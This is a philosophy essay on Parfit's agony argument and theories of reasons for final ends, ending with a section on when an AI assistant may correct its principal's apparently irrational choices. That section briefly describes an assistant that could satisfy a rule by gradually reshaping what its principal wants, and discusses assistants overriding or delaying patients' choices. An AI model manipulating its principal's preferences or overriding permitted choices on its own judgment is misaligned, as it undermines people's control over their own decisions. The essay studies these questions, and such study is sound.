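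Hume said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's acknowledged lesser good to one's greater. The mountaineer does this if he leaves the rope at home while admitting that an afternoon of freedom is a smaller good to him than years without pain. Sobel holds that a fully rational person would give weight to those years, so he has given up one of Hume's most famous examples.

Sobel replies that instrumentalists have always accepted some limits on what people may prefer, such as transitivity. But a woman with circular preferences can make them transitive by changing any one of them. The mountaineer can comply with Sobel's principle only by starting to care about his later desires, so the principle requires him to have a particular concern, although it leaves open what he will want later.

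Sobel keeps Hume's view of where reasons begin. On his account, a person has a reason to want something only because he is for or against something at some time in his life. Sobel says that if Parfit won't call this a desire-based theory, its defenders should give up the name and keep the theory. That seems fair, because Parfit's argument would then have refuted only theories restricted to present desires.

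A value-based theorist will also notice that, on Sobel's theory, the coherent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people if he will never mind having done it. His victims dislike what he does, but their dislikes give him no reason to stop. To show that he has one, Parfit needs an argument about other people's agony, and many people find it less obvious that everyone has a reason to care about others' agony than about their own.

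### Accepting that he has no reason

Desire-based theorists can also base reasons only on present desires and accept, as Street does, that the mountaineer has no reason to avoid his future agony. As Shemmer describes this position, nearly all of us now want to avoid future pain, or at least want our lives to go well, and we wrongly assume that what is true of us must be true of everyone. If we managed to imagine a consistent person with no such desire, we would stop thinking that he had a reason to avoid future agony.

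Shemmer agrees with Street that only present concerns are a basic source of reasons, but he thinks she overlooks how often people believe they should look after their health even when their present desire to neglect it is stronger. In his view, they believe this because temptation and social pressure make us misjudge how much we care about things. In his example, Ilya, who is 20, is planning a road trip and knows that his friends will urge him to drive too fast, so he adopts a policy of giving his future suffering great weight. He protects the policy as a constitution protects a law. If a law can be repealed only by a two-thirds majority, each vote for repeal counts three-quarters as much as it would under simple majority rule.

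To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that avoiding a crash matters 4 units to Ilya and arriving early matters 3, but arriving early seems to matter 5 when his friends are shouting in the back. He counts the 5 at three-quarters of its value, which gives 3.75, so he keeps to the speed limit. If arriving early seemed to matter 6, he would count it as 4.5 and speed up.

The policy makes sense for Ilya because he does care about his future and is likely to forget how much. If the mountaineer truly doesn't care, he has nothing to protect, and on Shemmer's theory he has no reason to use a rope. Shemmer does help to explain why this is so hard to believe, since a young man who says he doesn't care at all about breaking his neck is very probably wrong about himself.

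Shemmer also thinks the evidence is against Parfit and Sobel, because people give very different weights to their futures and we don't usually call them irrational for it. But people often do call smokers and reckless drivers irrational for giving their futures too little weight. And even if no single weight is correct, a weight of zero could still be unacceptable. Parfit's argument requires only that future agony gives everyone some reason to avoid it.

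### Having no reason and being irrational

Parfit's agony argument is about reasons. Whether anyone is irrational is a further question for him, because it depends on the person's beliefs, as with the hotel guest who jumps into the canal. On his view, a desire is rational if it depends on beliefs whose truth would give the person a reason to have it. He calls a desire irrational only when the person's beliefs, if true, would make it clearly and strongly contrary to reason. He compares "irrational" to "wicked", which we also keep for extreme cases.

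Parfit can therefore call the mountaineer irrational, since the mountaineer knows exactly what a fall would do to him. Parfit holds that the rationality of a desire depends only on the person's non-normative beliefs, those that aren't about reasons. The mountaineer believes the facts that give him a reason to be careful, so on this view he can't defend himself by saying he sincerely believes that future pain gives him no such reason.

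Someone who shares Broome's use of "rational" can accept the whole agony argument without calling the mountaineer irrational. So even if Parfit's argument succeeds, he needs a further claim about rationality to show that a final end can be irrational.

Parfit also distinguishes whether a desire is rational from whether it is useful. If he knew that someone would torture him tomorrow, he might be better off wanting to be tortured, because he could then look forward to it. It might be rational to make himself want this if he could, but the desire itself would still be irrational.

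### What value-based theories still have to explain

Parfit says that truths about reasons are irreducibly normative, meaning that we can't restate them as truths about psychology or anything else in the natural world. It is an ordinary fact that a fall would hurt. On his view, it is a further truth, of a different kind, that this fact counts in favour of using a rope. A desire-based theorist can avoid such truths by saying that having a reason just is having a desire that some act would serve. But Parfit points out that a desire-based theory can also treat reasons as irreducible.

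It is also unclear how anyone could know such truths. According to an article about Parfit's book, quoted in *Does Anything Matter*, we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony just as we can grasp that 1 + 1 = 2. The comparison captures how obvious the claim about agony seems to most people. But someone who gets his sums wrong will eventually find himself with too little change, while the mountaineer may never discover anything he failed to predict. He already knows that he will hate the pain and wish he had used a rope, and he doesn't see why that should matter to him today.

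Matters of taste create another difficulty. Sobel (2005) concludes in *Pain for Objectivists* that nobody has yet explained our reasons in matters of mere taste as plausibly as a desire-based theory does. A woman who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla has a reason to choose chocolate, and that reason seems to come from her preference. Parfit can say that it comes from her enjoyment, but on his account she enjoys the chocolate because she happens to like the taste. Tanyi (2010), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, tries to show that likes and dislikes are no exception to the rule that desires rest on reasons. If he is right, Parfit was wrong to say that we have no reasons for our likes and dislikes. Otherwise, a value-based theorist has to explain why liking a taste is enough to give us a reason when wanting a saucer of mud is not.

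Another objection is that value-based theorists disagree about what we have reason to want. Parfit says that, according to all value-based theories, we have a reason to avoid pain. But some defenders of these theories think that we have most reason to want whatever is best for everyone, and others think that we may care more about ourselves and the people we love. Some think that things can be worth achieving even if they do nobody any good, or that it can be worth showing loyalty to a dead friend. This disagreement is strange if people can simply see what they have reason to want. A desire-based theorist can easily explain it by saying that people want different things.

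Parfit could reply that people also disagree about difficult questions in mathematics. But mathematicians can usually settle their disagreements by checking a proof, and philosophers have no comparable way to settle what is worth wanting. Parfit thinks so many people accept desire-based theories because they concentrate on reasons for acting, where the two kinds of theory often have the same implications, and overlook reasons for wanting. That may explain how economists came to define rationality in terms of desires, but not why Street, who has thought carefully about reasons for wanting, still denies that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.

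## Whether taking means to an end requires a reason for the end

Parfit argues against people who deny that there are reasons for final ends. These people usually accept that a person should take the means to her ends, and Korsgaard tries to show that they can't accept this unless there are reasons for ends too. Two odd characters help explain why she might be right.

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees that is off. Smithies and Weiss quote his description in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and the state is nothing more than this disposition. Quinn could not see how it gave him any reason to turn on a radio, even if doing so had no downside.

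In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe invited anyone who thinks that people can want anything at all to tell somebody "I want a saucer of mud". The other person will probably ask what for. If told it isn't for anything, he will try to find out what is supposed to be good about the mud, perhaps by asking whether it symbolizes something or is somehow delightful.

Gosling explains in *Desirability Characterisations* that Anscombe thought this questioning has to end in an answer that shows the thing as desirable, after which there is no point in asking again. "It's pleasant" may be such an answer, but "I just want it" is not. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her view that a man must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and adds that this aspect must really be one of the many forms of good. So a man could want the mud because he thinks it is beautiful,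 even if he is wrong about that, since beauty is one of those forms.

If Anscombe is right, a man who can say nothing in favour of his saucer of mud doesn't want it, and nobody can want to drink petrol for its own sake without seeing something good in doing so. Some of the instrumentalist's hardest cases would then be impossible. But people do seem to want things without seeing any good in them. Someone walking to work may want to avoid the cracks in the pavement and be unable to say why, and it seems forced to insist that she secretly thinks it is fun.

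### Whether the radio man wants anything

Smithies and Weiss assume that Quinn's man acts intentionally, so he will enter a room because he believes it contains radios, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. Many philosophers define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to move a person to act, and by that definition he wants to turn on radios.

Smithies and Weiss deny that the radio man, who is disposed to turn on radios, has any reason to do so. They imagine him asking himself why he keeps doing it. He doesn't enjoy it and it benefits nobody. He knows about his disposition only from watching what he does, and being disposed to do something is no argument for doing it. He could reasonably conclude that he has no reason to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss hold that if a person has a reason, in the sense that bears on whether he acts rationally given what he knows,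 then it must be reasonable for him to believe on reflection that he has it. So the radio man has no reason, and they infer that he has no desire either, because he never feels attracted to turning on radios. On their view, desires give people reasons only because desires are dispositions to have feelings of attraction.

An instrumentalist can accept most of this. Hubin observes that people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings and to get tongue-tied around celebrities, but nobody thinks they value doing so. Fehige defines desire by the pleasure of fully representing a thing, so he could also say that the radio man has no desire.

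But Hubin suspects that Quinn would not have been satisfied. Suppose the radio man comes to love the sight of a dial lighting up, and sulks when someone else gets to the switch first. Turning on a radio now seems quite sensible, but a value-based theorist can say this is because he will enjoy it. If we take away the enjoyment and leave him only warm feelings about radios playing in empty houses after his death, it is less clear that he has a reason to arrange for them to play. Quinn could then ask again how a fact about someone's psychology, however rich, gives that person a reason to do anything.

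### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard raises much the same problem by asking why people have to take the means to their ends. In passages that Hubin quotes from *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she assumes that a norm can guide people only if they can violate it. She also takes Hume to hold that a person's end is whatever they want most, and that their actions show what that is.

Broome describes a hotel guest who intends to live but sits singing on the windowsill while the hotel burns. If people's conduct shows what they want most, the guest most wants to sit and sing, and he takes good means to that end. On that assumption, nobody can fail to take the means to their ends, so the principle that people should take them gives no guidance.

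To avoid this result, an instrumentalist has to distinguish a person's ends from what the person actually pursues. Korsgaard sees two ways to do it. One is to say that a person's ends are the things he has reason to want, which abandons instrumentalism. The other is to say that his ends are what he "really wants", as opposed to whatever tempts him at the moment. But an instrumentalist who calls someone irrational for giving in to temptation is saying that the person ought to do what he really wants. Because that "ought" is not about taking means to an end, Korsgaard concludes that the instrumental principle can't be the only principle of practical reason.

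Korsgaard holds that willing an end means committing oneself to it. The guest has given himself a law that covers both the end and the means, and he is irrational because he breaks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard thinks that someone who wills an end must regard it as good in some sense and believe there is a reason to pursue it.

*Practical Nihilism* describes Korsgaard's strategy as an attack on two fronts. Instrumentalism lies between nihilism, on which there are no practical reasons at all, and views on which there are also reasons for ends. Korsgaard holds that any argument for accepting instrumentalism over nihilism equally supports accepting reasons for ends, and that any objection to reasons for ends applies equally to instrumentalism. An instrumentalist could still retreat to nihilism, the position that the sceptical reading attributes to Hume,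 but Korsgaard assumes that nobody can live as a nihilist.

*Practical Nihilism* replies that people already care surprisingly little about whether their means work. Doctors used ineffective treatments for centuries without checking them. More recently, surgeons injected cement into fractured bones, and when two careful studies found this no better than a placebo, some insisted they had seen it help many patients. This is good evidence that people are bad at choosing means. But we criticise the surgeons because the injections did not achieve their end of relieving pain, so the example relies on the standard that a nihilist rejects.

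### Plans that people think are bad

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is a kind of commitment, but denies that people have to endorse what they commit themselves to. Many people, for example, put great intelligence into procrastinating while believing they ought to be working. Wallace imagines a teacher who skips a class to go to the beach on the first warm day of the summer term. The pleasures of the beach attract him, but he doesn't accept that they give him a reason to miss the class.

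Suppose the teacher intends to catch the only bus to the beach, knows he must leave now to catch it, and stays in his chair. He has made the same sort of mistake as the hotel guest, although he never thought his end was worth pursuing. So the instrumental principle seems to apply to ends that people don't endorse.

Korsgaard replies that unless a person acts on a general principle about what he has reason to do, we can't distinguish his choosing from an impulse moving him. Wallace answers that a choice only has to be a plan that the person might fail to carry out. The teacher's plan to go to the beach meets that condition whatever he thinks of the plan.

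She also argues that someone who always lets timidity, idleness or depression stop him never really wills an end, and so is not an agent at all. This may be true, but the teacher can miss one bus and still be an agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument therefore gives people no reason to take the means to their ends on every occasion.

Even if Korsgaard is right about willing, her argument so far requires only that people *believe* their ends are worth pursuing. Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants other people to suffer, could sincerely believe that their suffering is worth bringing about and take the means to it. To show that he is making a mistake, Korsgaard needs a further argument that reason forbids some ends. She argues that anyone who chooses at all is committed to Kant's moral law. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reports that by 2009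 she regarded the instrumental principle as merely an aspect of a requirement that applies to everyone regardless of their ends. If this further argument works, it refutes instrumentalism directly, but without it the point about means doesn't show that Caligula is mistaken.

### Hubin's reply

Hubin compares the view that Korsgaard attacks to the king in *The Little Prince*, who wants everyone to obey him and therefore commands only what people will do anyway. The king forbids the little prince to yawn, but orders him to yawn after learning that he can't help it. He will also command the sunset, at about twenty to eight, when the sun is due to set. If a theory infers people's ends from their conduct, its advice is similarly limited to what they will do anyway.

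Hubin thinks instrumentalists can easily avoid this by saying that a person's ends are the things she values for their own sake. His example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. Amelia wants to avoid arguments but keeps saying things that start them, so her conduct fails to serve her ends. Suppose she learns to hold her tongue because she thinks harmony will eventually make her mother less overbearing, when in fact only standing up to her mother would work. Her conduct now serves the harmony she is pursuing, but that harmony doesn't serve her end. An instrumentalist can criticise her in both cases without claiming that she has a reason to want a healthy relationship.

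Hubin also doubts that people must be able to violate a norm for it to be a norm. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks that, unknown to them, were fake. A participant who refused because he thought it wrong to hurt innocent people was following a norm, even though pressing the button could not have hurt anyone. For Hubin, it matters instead that norms are not made to fit what people will do anyway.

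One complaint against instrumentalists is that they assume people ought to do what they really want. Hubin answers that this is just what instrumentalists believe, and that repeating it adds nothing to their theory. But he concedes that the theory includes both a rule for passing reasons from ends to means and the claim that reasons begin with what a person values. The real difficulty lies in that claim. If an end can give someone a reason to take the means only when there is a reason for the end, and there are no reasons for final ends, then nobody has a reason to do anything.

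Hubin rejects the assumption that an end needs a reason behind it, by analogy with law. A parking regulation is valid because a council made it under powers given by a more basic law. If we keep asking what makes each law valid, we reach the rule that determines what counts as law in that country. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that this rule is neither valid nor invalid. Officials simply accept it, and asking whether it is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. Hubin thinks final ends play a similar role. An act is "rationally advisable" for someone if it is suitably related to what she values, and it makes no sense to ask whether what she values is itself rationally advisable.

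The analogy answers the charge of incoherence, but it makes the instrumentalist's claims much weaker. A woman can agree that a law is valid and still wonder whether to obey it. Similarly, a man who knows that drinking petrol would best serve what he values can still wonder whether to drink it, because Hubin's theory only describes how drinking it relates to the man's values. Hubin accepts this and says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in his sense. He also grants that people are free to find his question uninteresting.

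Parfit is asking what counts in favour of an act, so he would say that Hubin is answering a different question. That is only partly fair, since Amelia presumably does want to know what would serve her ends. But if this is all Hubin means, he can't use his theory to show that nothing counts in favour of one final end over another.

### Whether there is a general norm about means

The philosopher Stephen Finlay denies that there is a general norm of reason requiring people to take the means to their ends. In *Against All Reason*, he sets two tests for such a norm. It must be reasonable to expect people to follow it, and they must be able to violate it. Finlay argues that some versions of the norm pass one test and some pass the other, but none passes both.

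The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who wants a BMW but doesn't intend to take the kind of job that would pay for one. If wanting something is enough to make it an end, he fails to take the means to his end, but it would be unreasonable to expect him to take them. If a person instead has an end only when he is fully set on achieving it, we can expect him to take the means. But if he doesn't, we may say that he was never fully set on the end, so he can't violate the norm that requires people to take the means to their ends.

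Broome's guest is supposed to fall between these cases, because he intends to live but does nothing. Finlay's argument therefore depends partly on whether we can describe the guest without changing what we mean by "intention" halfway through.

Finlay proposes instead that each desire creates its own requirement to pursue the means to its object. This need not bring back the general norm, because a generalisation about requirements need not be a further requirement, though a critic may suspect otherwise since the proposal applies to every desire. Every promise creates an obligation, for example, yet nobody has to make an extra promise to keep her promises. It is harder to explain why a desire should create a requirement at all, and Quinn could ask for that explanation for each desire.

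### A tortoise who will not draw conclusions

Some instrumentalists hope to show that means-end reasoning has a special status by adapting a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise tells Achilles that he accepts two premises:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

He does not yet accept the conclusion:

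(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles persuades the tortoise to accept another premise, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles can add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, but the tortoise will accept that too and still not accept Z. More premises don't help, because the tortoise doesn't draw conclusions from the premises he has.

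A woman might intend to catch a train and believe that she must leave now to catch it, but not leave, because she never reasons from her ends to the means. If we gave her the further end of being instrumentally rational, leaving now would serve that end too, but she would still stay at home because she doesn't take the means to her ends.

The American philosopher James Dreier states a rule that, roughly, you ought to do an act if you desire something and believe the act will achieve it (quoted in Jollimore 2005, *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*). He concludes that nobody can give reasons to a person who lacks this rule, since she won't act on anything we tell her. Because people must accept the rule before they can respond to reasons at all, Dreier infers that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

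The inference is doubtful. A person has to be able to read to learn anything from a letter, but letters need not be about reading. Likewise, the woman may need means-end reasoning to act on any reason, but some of those reasons may still come from what is worth wanting. We can't argue the tortoise in the original dialogue into any belief, yet nobody infers that logic supplies all our reasons for belief. Jollimore points out that logic needs beliefs to work on, which have to come from somewhere else. He also notes that someone who rejects well-established science may be foolhardy without being illogical, and that we could take the same view of someone who rejects morality.

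Peter Railton, another American philosopher, uses the regress against a sceptic who asks why she should be practically rational. Railton thinks that by asking, she is already looking for something that would serve her ends, and that the regress shows her commitment to means-end reasoning can't be just one more end for her to drop. The sceptic could reply that it is a capacity rather than an end, and ask why she should exercise it. Brunero (2005) concludes only that instrumental rationality is a commitment to combining one's ends with the necessary means, so it can't also be one of the things to combine. This explains why adding an end doesn't help the woman with the train, but it doesn't support the view that all practical rationality is instrumental.

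Korsgaard has used the regress against philosophers like Parfit, who believe in irreducible truths about reasons. If someone doesn't apply such truths to her conduct, Korsgaard argues, telling her the further truth that she ought to apply them won't help. These philosophers can answer that a person who asks why she should do what she ought to do hasn't understood "ought". An instrumentalist can say the same of someone who asks why she should take the means to her ends, so the regress seems to favour neither side.

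### Giving up the end instead

Korsgaard's argument also depends on what the instrumental principle requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, he is required to intend the killing. On the wide-scope reading, he is required to intend the killing, give up his intention to stay in power, or give up his belief that staying in power requires intending the killing. Most people will prefer the wide-scope reading, because he can satisfy it without intending to kill anyone.

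This reading weakens Korsgaard's argument considerably. If reason required the king to take the means, it would be natural to ask what gave his end that authority. But the wide-scope requirement doesn't favour his end, so it can apply to him without a reason for that end. He can also violate it by keeping his ambition and his belief while making no decision about his rival. An instrumentalist can therefore criticise the hotel guest for combining an intention to live with a refusal to go through the window, without claiming that his life is worth saving or that he ought to do what he really wants.

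However, the guest could also comply with the wide-scope requirement by ceasing to intend to live. To claim that the guest has a reason to escape, an instrumentalist must add a desire-based theory of reasons, which the requirement does not support.

The wide-scope reading also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* supposes that the king can change neither his ambition nor his belief. He can then be coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, suggests that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves. A king who can't revise his ambition isn't governing himself in that respect, so he no longer has that reason to be coherent.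 But if he doesn't know that he can't revise it, and decides on the murder after careful thought, he does seem to be governing himself.

The three ways of complying don't seem equally rational either. A king who stops believing he needs to kill his rival, just because he would rather not kill him, is fooling himself. Giving up the throne seems better, though some philosophers think this escapes the requirement rather than satisfying it.

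An instrumentalist may also worry that the wide-scope requirement applies to everyone, whatever they want. Her opponents can say that if she accepts one such requirement, she has no principled reason to reject others, such as a requirement to care about future agony. She can answer that this one doesn't require anybody to want any particular thing for its own sake. But she still has to explain why people should be coherent. She can't say that coherence will get them what they want, since the king can become coherent by giving up what he wants.

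Jonathan Way suggests that a person who intends an end but not the means wastes effort, because she keeps monitoring her progress towards something she won't achieve. Joseph Raz's less demanding answer is that incoherence is a sign that someone's capacity for practical reasoning isn't working well, but need not give her a reason to become coherent on every occasion. A man who intends to poison his boss but never buys the poison is reasoning badly, but it would be strange to say that he has any reason to do better. An instrumentalist who accepts Raz's answer can still call the man incoherent.

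## What an AI assistant may correct on each view

An AI assistant will sometimes receive instructions that look like mistakes. One way to decide which to question is the own-standards rule, which lets an assistant correct only what is a mistake by the standards of its principal, the person it acts for. If a woman who wants gin is about to order petrol, the assistant may correct her, because she would call the order a mistake herself. It may not correct her if she wants petrol for its own sake and nothing else she cares about is at stake.

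The own-standards rule develops an older idea about what people should want from an AI. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this "intent alignment". He still counts an AI as aligned if it buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when she prefers oranges, since it was trying to get her what she wanted. He separated getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right, and he conceded that "what H wants", where H is the operator, still needed clarifying. The rule, which he did not propose, is a natural way to clarify that phrase when someone asks for one thing and seems to want another.

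Much technical work on AI alignment explains alignment in terms of preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a "preferentist" approach, on which people are rational if they maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and an AI is aligned with someone if it maximises the satisfaction of hers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still calls this the dominant technical paradigm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that expected utility theory covers how to act on preferences and limits how they may combine, but provides no standard for which preferences are worth having. An instrumentalist will answer that reason provides no such standard either. So whether the approach leaves something out depends partly on whether final ends can be irrational.

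### One operation, six principals

Suppose an assistant is booking operations for two patients. The first wants to recover in time for her daughter's wedding and asks for the 14th, because she thinks the wedding is on the 28th when it is actually on the 15th. The second prefers the hospital in Leeds to the one in York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds, and she pays a fee whenever she moves the booking. She says she doesn't care which hospital she is turning down.

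Two men choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a nearly painless one on Wednesday. One will start to mind the pain when Tuesday comes, and the other is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times. A near-biased woman wants to postpone her operation for three months, although she knows it will hurt more then. Gibbard's coherent anorexic asks the assistant to turn down an operation to fit a feeding tube, because she would rather starve than gain weight.

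The table shows what mistake, if any, these people make according to each view. On a full-information view, such as Brandt's, a desire is irrational if the person would lose it once vividly aware of the facts.

| Principal | Hume, strictly read | Moderate Humean | Full-information view | Value-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the date | Her belief | Her belief | Her belief | Her belief |
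| Circular preferences | None | The combination | Any preference that the facts would change | The combination, and perhaps one preference |
| Indifferent until Tuesday comes | None, unless he misjudges how he will feel | The same, unless people must give weight to later desires | His indifference, if the facts would end it | His indifference |
| Indifferent at all times | None | None | None, if his indifference survives the facts | His indifference |
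| Near-biased | None | None, if her preferences are consistent | Her preference, if the facts would change it | Disputed |
| Starving for a coherent ideal | None | None | None | Her ideal |

Everyone agrees about the wedding. The assistant should tell the woman the date, and she will thank it.

The views begin to disagree about the woman with circular preferences. A moderate Humean can criticise the combination, but Hume can't, because she believes nothing false. A full-information theorist asks whether she would keep each preference if she knew all the relevant facts, and she might keep all three. On a value-based theory, the answer depends on how good the hospitals are. If one is best and another is worst, her circular preferences must go against that ranking somewhere, so at least one of them is mistaken. If the hospitals are equally good, only the combination is at fault.

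In her case, the own-standards rule lets the assistant correct more than Hume would call a mistake of reason. She presumably wants to keep her money, so the assistant can point out that after three moves she will have paid three fees and be back in Leeds.

An assistant should be careful not to mistake a hard choice for a confused one. Someone who can't say whether she prefers a hospital in Leeds or one in York may still be unable to say even if the York hospital offers free parking. Her preferences are incomplete but not circular. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report an argument that people with such gaps in their preferences can avoid being exploited if they never accept an option they like less than one they turned down earlier. They think a good assistant would help her make an informed choice and would not pretend to know which hospital is better for her.

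The verdicts on the man who will start to mind on Tuesday depend partly on whether he must now give weight to what he will want later. The own-standards rule is hard to apply because the booking meets his standards on Sunday but not on Tuesday. Combining his preferences from different times would require someone to decide how much weight each time deserves, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out.

This difficulty does not arise for the man who is indifferent at all times. If he remains indifferent once he knows the facts, only a value-based theorist would say he is making a mistake. An assistant following the own-standards rule makes the Tuesday booking, and on a value-based theory it has then helped him suffer a great deal for nothing.

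Value-based theorists disagree about the near-biased woman, because some think the timing of a pain can matter. In *Brave New World?*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) is more confident that such people need help. He proposes AI "choice engines" that recommend options and correct for people's tendency to give too little weight to the future. His examples include a car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years.

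Sunstein adds in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that such steering should make people better off "as judged by themselves", which is close to the own-standards rule. If the woman wishes she didn't always put things off, her own judgment supports an earlier date. If she is happy to put things off, someone has to decide whether to go by her judgment now or her judgment in three months, just before her operation.

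Only a value-based theorist finds a mistake in the coherent anorexic's ideal. But an assistant could hardly ever be confident that it was dealing with her rather than with someone whose anorexia was wrecking other things she cared about. If the anorexia was wrecking those things, the own-standards rule would let the assistant say so.

### The mistake and the permission to correct it

The table covers the mistakes people make, but not what an assistant may do about them. On Hume's view, there are no errors of reason about final ends, so the own-standards rule misses none. But Hume could still be horrified by the starving woman's choice and approve of someone who prevented it. A value-based theorist could think the man who is indifferent at all times is plainly irrational and still hold that nobody else may choose the day of his operation.

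The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* makes a related distinction between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist thinks it is legitimate to interfere with the means a person chooses if they are likely to defeat her ends. A strong paternalist thinks it is also legitimate to interfere with ends that are mistaken or irrational. Both would restrain a man who is about to jump from a window because he believes he will float gently down. Only the strong paternalist would restrain him if he were jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

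The own-standards rule resembles weak paternalism, but it covers advice as well as interference. Someone who thinks final ends can be irrational need not be a strong paternalist, because she may also think people are entitled to make some mistakes.

### What counts as the principal's own standards

The phrase "own standards" can mean at least three things, and how much an assistant may correct depends on which of them it uses.

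On the simplest reading, a person's standards are her present desires. The assistant could then tell the mother about the wedding, but present desires can conflict. This morning a woman may want to cancel her operation because she is frightened, and also want to be well enough to walk in the hills next summer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at several levels of abstraction and over different stretches of time, and that it is unclear which an AI should treat as authoritative.

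*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) describes a medical case that shows how much can depend on this. Mr R., 42, breaks his neck when a horse throws him, and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with his mind clear, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the shock has cut him off from his long-held values, and wants to refuse his request.

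Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, because the intern judges Mr R. by values that are in some sense Mr R.'s own. He contrasts it with a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes because society thinks the patient's religion mistaken. He considers the intern's interference easier to justify, especially if Mr R. could come to agree with it by thinking it through. But if Mr R. has talked about his situation over a long period and still wants to die, Ben-Moshe thinks the doctors should accept that this is what he really wants. Without such a limit, anyone could override a patient indefinitely by claiming to know his deeper self.

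The case suggests a second reading, on which a person's standards are the desires she would have if she were informed and had reflected. An assistant could then question a choice that all her present desires support. For the man who is always indifferent to Tuesday pain, whether his choice violates his own standards depends on whether he would start to care about that pain once he had properly imagined it.

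Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because people's values also change in ways that more information does not explain. Someone may take up an art in order to learn to love it, or drift away from an old ambition. Her later values aren't better informed than her earlier ones, so the informed-preference test doesn't favour either.

The assistant may also cause the change. According to *Constructive Alignment*, if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, that definition cannot distinguish an AI that respects them from one that gets its way by shaping what they want. An assistant could obey the own-standards rule in the same empty way, by gradually persuading its principal to adopt standards it can easily meet.

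Asking people whether they are satisfied may not reveal this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the researchers had flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Users may be approving of help they would later regret, though the paper also allows that people may have a robust desire to defer.

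The third reading starts from the belief, which many people seem to hold, that some things are worth wanting and others are not. Suppose the man who is indifferent at all times believes this, and would not want to keep an end if there were good reason to give it up. He then treats his ends much as Christiano's AI treats the apples. He wants whatever is worth wanting, and not minding pain on Tuesdays is part of his best guess about what that is. Parfit's arguments are therefore relevant by his own standards, and if they are sound, the assistant can put them to him without breaking the rule.

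This allows a great deal of outside criticism. If a value-based theory is true, the rule leaves fewer errors uncorrected than it first seemed to, because anyone who wants to have the right ends has authorised the assistant to correct the wrong ones. If Hume is right, no end can fail the man's test, and the assistant can correct only his belief that there are reasons for or against having particular final ends.

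The danger is that the principal's standard becomes "whatever is correct", and the assistant then supplies its own opinion of what that is. Ben-Moshe's condition would help here too, by limiting the assistant to corrections the man could come to accept by deliberating. This reading also leaves out the people who worry value-based theorists most. If the coherent anorexic does not think any standard applies to her ideal, or could never reason her way out of it, this reading lets the assistant correct no more than the others do.

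### Why someone who believes in irrational ends might keep the rule

A value-based theorist might still want assistants to follow a narrower reading of the rule, because assistants may be bad at telling irrational ends from unusual ones. Parfit excused people who love cold showers, wish for parsley on the moon or accept a worse pain as a penance. A man who asks for surgery on a Tuesday may also have a practical reason, such as a sister who can drive him home that day.

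Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 10,000 people have odd final ends and that 1 in 100 of these ends is mistaken. The assistant catches 90 per cent of the mistaken ends and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others:

Mistaken ends that it flags: 90 of 100

Sound ends that it flags: 990 of 9,900

Share of flagged ends that are mistaken: 90 / (90 + 990), or about 8 per cent

An assistant with this record is wrong about eleven of every twelve people it flags, even though the record sounds accurate. Overriding all of them would be worthwhile only if correcting one mistaken end did more than eleven times as much good as interfering with one sound end did harm. To be right about more than half of the people it flags, the assistant would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to below about 0.9 per cent.

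The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general argument that people who judge rules by their consequences should not have a rule permitting paternalism if it usually does harm and nobody can tell when it will do good. But the result depends on how many odd ends are mistaken. If 1 in 10 were, half of the assistant's flags would be right.

Whether a delay is justified also depends on what is at stake. Many people would accept eleven needless delays to save one person from starving to death. The encyclopedia mentions the view that all of us would agree in advance to short interventions against suicide, since we know we are liable to depression. A short delay also gives others time to find out whether the person is ill, misinformed or quite sure.

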